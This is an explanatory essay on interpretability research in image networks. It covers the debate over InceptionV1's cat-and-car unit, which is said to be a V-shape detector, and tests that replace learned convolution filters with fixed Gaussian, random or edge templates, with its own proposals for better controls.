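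The autoencoders also divided units that had seemed to combine several functions. A boundary detector in layer 3b fires more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton found one direction for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, with the boundaries at the same orientation in both. Calling the unit a boundary detector is correct but omits its stronger response to fur, which a template for its kernels could not represent.

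The evidence on double curves is less decisive. One double-curve unit contributed mainly to three directions: a left curve, a right curve and a combination of the two. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty, the combined direction became weaker and the separate ones became stronger. This suggests that the combination was an imperfection of the autoencoder. But the penalty favours descriptions that use few directions at a time, so it could produce the split whether or not later layers treat the two curves separately. To test whether they do, one would need to change one direction and measure the effect on those layers. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents chosen examples, which show that such features exist but not how common they are.

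### The dispute over the cat-and-car unit

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a sign that networks store more features than they have units. Anthropic (2023) used it again to explain why the single neuron is not a natural unit of analysis for human understanding. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few units makes unrelated features share them because those features rarely occur at the same time.

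In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people behind that example, changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the main evidence for superposition. He now calls the unit a detector of V shapes, and thinks a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle share it because both have a pointed outline. In an account quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he says he found the name by looking at a familiar grid of images and wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might have in common. The same passages report more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

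A name chosen after looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly needs testing on other images, for the same reason that a template chosen after looking at a filter's weights does. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* provides some evidence of this kind, reporting that the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate the unit, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

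These cases count against the old name if it means that the unit detects only cats and cars. They do not rule out a unit that responds to V shapes and, separately, to cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. In that version, the disagreement is more about why these things excite the same unit than about which things excite it.

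Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. His main objection, according to IBTimes UK, is that the essay defines single-meaning units too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete understanding of it.

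The objection about loose definitions also affects the essay's statistics. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations.) He says these numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times reports that, with newer tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The model is the same and the sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the difference must come from the tools and the definition of success.

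Almost no units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the units in that layer are now easy to interpret. If he judged both versions by the same standard, a loose definition of "easy to interpret" cannot explain the change. This is good evidence that the architecture caused much of the confusion in late layers, but only indirect evidence about the cat-and-car unit, which belongs to the old network.

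### Telling a better name from a looser one

A broader name nearly always covers more of a unit's responses, so coverage alone cannot show that it is better. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 1% of images. One name applies to 2% of all images and covers 80% of the strong responses, while another applies to 20% of images and covers 95%. The unit responds strongly to 40% of the images that fit the narrow name, but to less than 5% of those that fit the broad one. The broad name misses fewer strong responses, but it is much less useful for predicting what the unit will do.

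Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and several other things, then explains that they all come from Italy. A person who searches long enough can probably find some property shared by any short list of objects. To test whether the neuron responds to Italian origin, a researcher would show it Italian products that were not on the list, and the same kinds of product from other countries.

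For the cat-and-car unit, the most useful pictures are those for which the two names make different predictions:

| Picture | "Cats and cars" | "V shape" | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face, front of a car | yes | yes | yes |
| Pointed flames, fox's face | no | yes | yes |
| Snail's shell | no | no | no |
| Dobermann's face | no | unclear | no |
| Round-faced cat with folded ears, car seen from the side | yes | no | would help to decide |

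The dobermann shows why the name needs a definition before the test. Its long face tapers towards the nose and its ears are often pointed, so one person could count it as a V shape. Another could exclude it because the unit does not respond to it. If the definition can change to fit each new picture, the test can never show that the name is wrong.

To make the definition exact, a researcher could draw Vs that vary in angle, direction and sharpness of the tip, as with the curve detectors, and measure the unit's response to each. The researcher could then compare its response to a cat's face with its response to a plain V that has the same outline. If the drawing excites the unit about as much as the face does, the V explains most of the response. If the face excites it much more, the unit also responds to something specific to cats, perhaps fur or eyes, and "V shape" is an incomplete name.

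One of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a language model, has passed a stricter test than the V shape has so far. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says the neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparently random strings from web addresses. The strings were in Base64, a standard encoding for text, and when he decoded them they contained words with "pr". Decoding follows fixed rules, so it leaves far less room for judgement than deciding whether a pool table is V-shaped.

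Finding out why cats and cars share a unit requires a separate experiment. Cammarata says superposition could combine features in many almost equally good ways, so the particular grouping means very little. If superposition is the reason, networks retrained from other random weights should usually pair cats with something else. If the shared outline is the reason, cats' faces and car fronts should share a unit far more often than other pairs of objects that appear equally often in the training images. The retrained networks would also show whether pointed flames and foxes join them.

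Other researchers have begun to test descriptions of neurons more systematically, mostly in language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, evaluates descriptions by detection, simulation and input synthesis. Broadly, these test whether someone can use a description to predict when a neuron fires, predict how strongly it fires, and write new inputs that excite it. The paper also compares neurons with random directions in the model's activity.

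A description can pass all of these tests and still miss what a neuron contributes to the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open language model. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John. Looking at contributions this way, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

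That result does not carry over directly to InceptionV1, a much older and smaller image network, but the method does. Cammarata applied similar reasoning to another famous example, a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog units in the next layer. It was originally thought that later units could recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do. For the cat-and-car unit, the question is whether later units use its output as a sign of a pointed outline on any object, or combine it with other evidence to recover "cat" and "car" separately. Switching the unit off and measuring which later responses change, for foxes and flames as well as for cats and cars, would help to answer this.

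## Replacing learned filters with templates

If a learned filter works as a Gaussian blur, the network should keep working if researchers replace the filter with a Gaussian blur. Researchers test this in two ways. In a *swap test*, they replace a trained network's filters with templates and leave all its other weights unchanged. In *frozen training*, they fix the templates before training and train only the rest of the network.

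The two tests can give very different results for the same templates. When Lindeberg and colleagues put eight idealised Gaussian templates into ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, its ImageNet accuracy was 65.7% after a swap and 82.5% after frozen training, compared with 82.8% for the original network. In frozen training, the other weights can adapt to the templates' errors, so a good result shows that a network can work with the templates. Only the swap tests whether the templates can replace the filters that the original network learned.

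### Swapping in eight patterns

Babaiee and colleagues ran swap tests with the master key filters and with other sets of patterns from the same autoencoder. They replaced each depthwise filter with the closest pattern in the set, rescaled and shifted to fit, and did no further training. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%:

| Network | Original | 50 evenly spaced patterns | 25 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 master key filters | 8 random filters |
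|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 80.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

The choice of patterns matters as well as their number. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny becomes almost useless with ten evenly spaced patterns, but its score drops by only 6.3 points with the eight selected ones.

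The search picked those eight patterns for their effect on Tiny's accuracy, which gives them an advantage in that network. Tiny is the only one of the seven networks Babaiee and colleagues tested in which the eight did better than 50 evenly spaced patterns. They did 1.2 to 2.0 points worse in the other four ConvNeXt V2 models and more than 3 points worse in the two HorNet models. But HorNet kept most of its accuracy despite its substantially different design, so the patterns are not specific to ConvNeXt.

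The loss in accuracy also depends on how much disturbance a network tolerates. In the ConvNeXt V2 family, it shrinks steadily with size, from 7.2 points in Pico to 3.5 in Huge. Yet in the 2024 survey, only 82% of Huge's filters matched a pattern, compared with 97% of Tiny's. The share of matching filters is therefore a poor predictor of the accuracy lost by replacing them. Perhaps larger networks have more channels that do similar work, so errors in one matter less. HorNet Tiny also kept 66.3% accuracy with the same ten patterns that reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to 1.0%.

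In the published swaps, the learned weights still determine which pattern replaces each filter and the replacement's scale and sum, so a filter with the "Gaussian" pattern does not necessarily blur. The swaps therefore test the pattern of the weights but not the sum that the name implies, which is zero for a derivative and positive for a blur. A stricter swap would give each template that sum.

### From patterns to formulas

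Lindeberg and colleagues repeated the swap in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with formulas in place of the eight learned patterns. They chose the widths of the Gaussians in six ways:

| How the widths were chosen | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| Matching the spread of the weights, continuous formula | 64.0% |
| Matching the spread of the weights, formula for the grid | 65.7% |
| Smallest absolute differences, two widths per filter | 62.7% |
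| Smallest absolute differences, one width per filter | 61.0% |
| Smallest squared differences, two widths per filter | 62.3% |
| Smallest squared differences, one width per filter | 63.8% |

With 50,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy figure is about 0.2 points, so most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. The closer of the two least-squares fits gave the lower accuracy, so the differences are not explained by how closely the templates match the learned weights.

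The comparison has one weakness as evidence against weight distance. Lindeberg and colleagues fitted the formulas to the eight master key filters, each counted once, but the network's accuracy depends on the 6,624 filters the formulas replaced. The single blob template replaced about 63% of them. A formula could therefore move closer to its master key filter while moving further from the learned filters it replaced. Measuring the formulas' distance to all 6,624 filters would show whether the ranking still fails.

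Even the best formulas score 11 points lower than the patterns they idealise (65.7% against 76.7%), nearly twice the drop from replacing the original filters with the eight patterns. The blob and the sharpening kernel correlate with their patterns at more than 0.99, so most of the drop from using formulas probably comes from the six derivative templates, which fit less closely and cover the other 23% of the filters.

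Replacing only the filters assigned to Filters 1 to 4 could help settle the dispute over what to call those patterns. An analyst would test the network once with one-pixel shifts in their place and once with two-pixel differences, leaving everything else as learned. If the network worked much better with shifts, "shift" would be the better name, regardless of the correlation scores. Replacing one group at a time would also make it easier to tell which template caused a drop in performance, because errors would not build up across all 18 depthwise layers.

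### A control with the same error

Babaiee and colleagues argue that the collapse with eight random filters shows how sensitive the networks are to their filters, and that the success of the master key filters can't be a coincidence. But the random filters have the wrong shape and also fit the learned filters much less closely than the master key filters do, so either difference could explain the collapse.

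If the weights of the eight random patterns were independent, the best match to a learned 7×7 filter would typically have a correlation of only about 0.25. The fitted kernel would then explain about 6% of the variance among the filter's weights. It would also have only a quarter of the original's contrast, because the fit scales down a pattern that matches badly. A network could fail after any change that large, so the collapse is weak evidence about the particular shapes that succeeded.

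A better control uses kernels that are as far from the learned filter as the template is, but in a random direction. Let f̂ be the learned filter after subtracting its mean and scaling it to length 1, and let r be its correlation with the template. Draw random noise v with zero mean and length 1, perpendicular to f̂, and form

$$g=r^2\hat f+r\sqrt{1-r^2}\;v.$$

With the original scale and mean restored, this kernel has the same length as the fitted template, the same correlation r with the learned filter, and the same squared error. For r = 0.9, it is 0.81 parts learned filter and 0.39 parts noise.

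If the network is much more accurate with the templates than with other kernels equally close to the learned filters, the templates' errors must fall mainly where they have little effect on accuracy. That would be good evidence for the templates. If accuracy is equal, any kernel that close to the learned filter would work, and the result would not favor the Gaussian shape. If the templates do worse, they must consistently lack something that the network uses.

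Independent noise may still be too easy a control to beat or to match, depending on the layer's input. On smooth maps, the effects of independent noise partly cancel, while a smooth error in the template adds up. An alternative avoids this by reflecting the template across the learned filter:

$$g'=2r^2\hat f-r\,\hat t.$$

The reflected kernel also has the same length and squared error as the fitted template, and the same correlation with the learned filter. The part of its error perpendicular to the learned filter is the fitted template's with the signs reversed. For r = 0.9, the reflected kernel has a correlation of 0.9 with the learned filter but only 0.62 with the template. If learned filters are templates plus leftover noise, moving them towards the template should do less damage than moving them equally far towards the reflected kernel.

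Babaiee and colleagues use only random filters as a control in their swap tests, and Lindeberg and colleagues compare their formulas only with each other. Both sets of results show that the templates preserve much of what the filters do, but not that Gaussian shapes preserve more than other shapes that fit equally well.

### Training around fixed templates

For frozen training, Lindeberg and colleagues used the templates that had done best in the swap. They ran each version three times, with these results:

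| Depthwise filters | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Learned | 82.79% ± 0.09 |
| Eight master key filters, frozen | 82.70% ± 0.02 |
| Eight idealised templates, frozen | 82.55% ± 0.03 |
| Idealised templates with learned widths | 82.61% ± 0.06 |

The widths matter much less here than in the swap, where different ways of choosing them changed accuracy by up to 4.7 points. When Lindeberg and colleagues let training adjust the widths, the average horizontal width of the Filter 5 templates fell from 1.11 pixels to 0.63, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. That version also used a slightly different formula for the Gaussian. If the rest of the network can adapt to such different widths, its accuracy is poor evidence that any particular width describes the original filters.

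The frozen network also relied on earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to choose which of the eight templates to put in each position. They took the starting values of the other weights from a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The test shows that the templates can replace learned filters in this training procedure, but it cannot show that someone could have designed the whole network without learned filters.

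Babaiee and colleagues found similarly small drops in accuracy when they froze the master key filters and let training adjust a constant added to each filter's weights. ConvNeXt V2 Pico reached 80.2%, and HorNet Tiny reached 81.8%, half a percentage point below the original model.

On small datasets, frozen filters can outperform learned ones. With 3,680 photographs of cat and dog breeds, ConvNeXt Femto reached 36.3% accuracy when it learned its own filters and 66.4% with the eight frozen ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the frozen filters did slightly worse (96.3% against 96.9%). Good fixed filters leave the network less to learn from a small dataset. But a gain of 30 points can't mean that the network with learned filters was already using the same ones.

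### Frozen random filters

Frozen random filters can also work, which is the strongest reason for caution about frozen templates. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained common image networks without updating their randomly chosen spatial filters. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wider ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 lost 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy, while the other networks lost at least 16 points. On ImageNet, most networks lost 3.2 to 8.2 points, but ResNet-18 lost 35.

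The networks with small losses have pointwise convolutions after their spatial ones. Gavrikov and Keuper explain why this helps with a short lemma. If W_j are the spatial filters, X is the input and v_ij are the pointwise weights, then

$$\sum_j v_{ij}\,(W_j*X)=\Big(\sum_j v_{ij}W_j\Big)*X.$$

The left side applies the filters and then mixes their outputs, while the right side applies a single new filter made from the same mixture of the old ones. Training can therefore build new spatial filters by learning the pointwise weights, without changing the old filters.

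Nine random 3×3 filters are almost always enough to build any 3×3 filter for a single input channel, because a 3×3 filter has nine weights. In a standard convolution with C input channels, each filter has 9C weights, so building any filter takes 9C random ones. If the layer has as many output channels as input channels, that is nine times its usual number of filters.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the effect of adding filters in ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18. They followed each spatial convolution directly with a pointwise one and multiplied the number of spatial filters by an expansion factor. The ImageNet results, from one run each, closely follow the count:

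| Network | Spatial filters frozen at random | Spatial filters learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-18d | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| With pointwise layers, expansion 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| Expansion 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Expansion 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

At an expansion of 8, most of the gap is gone. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet with frozen random filters and an expansion of 128 averaged 91.9%, slightly above the 91.6% of the original network with learned filters. Equal accuracy with frozen Gaussian templates does not by itself show that a network uses Gaussians, just as this result does not show that the original network uses random filters.

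### Where recombination stops

The lemma is exact only if there is no nonlinear operation between the two convolutions. Gavrikov and Keuper removed the normalisation and activation between these convolutions in their controlled experiments, but most real networks have at least one of them. Their results with unmodified networks suggest that recombination still helps when the lemma is not exact.

In a depthwise convolution, each input channel has only one filter, so the pointwise layer that follows can rescale that filter but can't mix it with others for the same channel. It can build a new filter only if several channels carry the same or nearly the same map and each has a different filter. An earlier pointwise layer can make such copies, which may be why MobileNetV2 did well despite its depthwise filters. Building an arbitrary 7×7 filter this way could take 49 copies, about half of the 96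 channels in the first stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny.

Lindeberg and colleagues describe what a network could do with such combinations of their own templates. The derivative in any direction φ is

$$\partial_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;\partial_x+\sin\varphi\;\partial_y,$$

so horizontal and vertical derivatives together can give a diagonal edge detector, even though no template is diagonal. Subtracting one off-centre difference from its mirror image gives a second derivative, which detects lines. The eight templates cannot supply a mixed second derivative in the same way, and Lindeberg and colleagues suggest trying it as a ninth filter. These combinations describe what the whole set of filters could do, not what any particular unit does.

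Random filters also become less useful as filter size increases. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, freezing the filters reduced accuracy more as their size grew from 3×3 to 9×9, although enough expansion closed the gap at every size. Gavrikov and Keuper found that large learned filters vary mostly near the centre, while mixtures of independent random filters vary equally at every position.

Much of the success of frozen Gaussian templates could come from their being smooth and centred. In the frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny networks of Trockman and colleagues, smooth, centred random filters did far better than independent random filters and came within a point of ordinary training. To find out how much the templates' exact shapes add, researchers would have to train a network with frozen smooth, centred random filters in the same way as the one with templates.

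### Sixteen edge kernels against random ones

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) compared hand-picked and random filters within one design. They replaced the convolutions of ResNet18 with depthwise layers that use only 16 hand-picked 3×3 edge kernels, and followed each depthwise layer with a learned pointwise layer. The resulting network, PFNet18, has 13% as many trainable weights as ResNet18.

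It did better than ResNet18 on three of six datasets and worse on the other three. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, it reached 80.7% against 73.4%, but on a set of 200 bird species it reached 53.0% against 58.5%. These comparisons change the whole architecture, so they can't isolate the effect of the edge kernels. Tests on the flower photographs, averaged over five runs, do this better:

| Starting kernels | Never updated | Trained |
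|---|---|---|
| Edge kernels | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| Random kernels | 74.0% | 74.5% |

Frozen edge kernels beat frozen random ones by nearly 7 points. Training the random kernels hardly helped, so training did not produce an equally good set. The result for the frozen master key filters needs this kind of comparison. The experiment's main limits are its small network and its single dataset, which has just 2,040 training images.

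The edge kernels' advantage may come from removing overall brightness rather than from their edge shapes. All 16 sum to zero, and together they can produce every 3×3 kernel that does. The random kernels came from a uniform distribution and need not sum to zero, so they also pass on overall brightness. Testing random kernels with their means subtracted would distinguish between these explanations.

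Other design choices mattered as much as the kernels. Linse and colleagues blurred the feature maps before the network's shortcut connections skipped every second pixel. Without this blur, PFNet18's accuracy on the flowers was 72.4%, lower than ResNet18's. Removing the ReLU between each edge kernel and the following pointwise convolution reduced accuracy to 75.2%. That change makes the recombination lemma apply more exactly, so the network's success with edge kernels must depend on more than combining them into new linear filters.

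### Filters from another network

If general-purpose filters exist, a network should be able to use filters that another network learned for a different task. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. The researchers trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them and trained the rest of the new network on the natural half.

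The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one that learned its own filters. Accuracy was also the same when only the filters of the first three layers were copied and repeated throughout the network. Shuffling the filters across layers lowered it only to 86.2%. The changes in filter shape from layer to layer evidently matter little when the other weights can adapt.

Yosinski and colleagues found in 2014 that copying deeper layers hurt performance, but they froze entire layers, including the mixing of channels. A depthwise transfer still lets the network learn that mixing. Babaiee and colleagues also transferred whole layers of ResNet-50, which kept 92.5% of its original accuracy. Smaller ResNets kept much less, so the 2014 result may be partly due to the size of the network.

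They then moved filters between datasets of very different kinds, using ConvNeXt Femto. On the cat and dog photographs, the original network reached 36.3%. Freezing its own trained filters and training the rest again raised this to 52.4%, which makes that figure the fair baseline for filters from elsewhere:

| Source of the frozen filters | Accuracy on cats and dogs |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 52.4% |
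| ImageNet | 56.0% |
| Photographs of food | 61.9% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 63.9% |

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that larger datasets produce more general filters. Most of their comparisons support this, but ImageNet, by far the largest source, did worse here than food or sketches. A filter does not need to come from pictures of animals to be useful for recognising them. None of the comparisons uses frozen random filters, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from specific learned shapes and how much from smooth, centred filters in general.

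Freezing the pointwise weights instead reduced accuracy much more. On food photographs, the network's original accuracy was 87.6%. Retraining it with its own depthwise filters frozen gave 87.3%, but retraining it with its own pointwise weights frozen gave only 63.6%. Since these weights came from the same dataset, the drop does not show that they were too specialised. Freezing the pointwise layers also leaves the network far fewer weights to adjust, because a pointwise layer with 768 channels in and out has 589,824 weights, while a 7×7 depthwise layer with the same number of channels has 37,632.

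### Writing a whole circuit by hand

In all these tests, learned weights still mix the channels, and they can compensate for a wrong template or give a correct one an unexpected role. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the mixing weights by hand too, building artificial versions of InceptionV1's curve detectors from their understanding of how the learned ones work.

The circuit builds curves in stages:

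1. Gabor-like filters respond to stripes and edges at particular orientations.
2. The next units combine these responses into rough line detectors.
3. Later units combine the rough lines into clearer lines and simple curves.
4. The curve detectors give positive weights to lines and simple curves that lie along the curve they detect.

Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* calls the result a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. A small Python program filled in the weights, about 50,000 in all. This is feasible because many of the units are rotated copies of each other, so once a researcher has a rule for one orientation, the program can apply it to the rest.

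Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial and learned detectors on drawn curves of various radii and directions and found approximately the same responses. The artificial detectors were less robust to colour and texture. Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, makes the stronger claim that inserting the hand-written units into the network could "(mostly) recover the original performance". The comparison on drawn curves is more specific evidence, but it tests only the feature that the researchers set out to reproduce. Measuring performance on photographs would also test whatever else the learned units contribute.

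Rebuilding a circuit by hand tests the labels given to many filters at once. A hand-written curve detector works only if the line detectors that feed it respond to lines, at the right orientations and with the right signs. If the researchers had mistaken a shift filter for an edge detector in the first layer, the error would have carried through to the curves. The weights, biases and nonlinearities also have to work together across channels, which correlating a filter with a single grid does not test. Unlike the swapped ConvNeXt filters, the hand-written ones did not take their scale and mean from learned weights.

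A working copy shows that the proposed method can detect curves, but other methods may also work. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes from its learned weights, which follow the same arrangement. Editing the original network can add to such evidence. For example, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks from another InceptionV1 circuit caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

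Copying the units one by one also assumes that they are the right pieces to copy. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes InceptionV1's curve units as fragments of one continuous structure, which a single group of learned directions covers without gaps.
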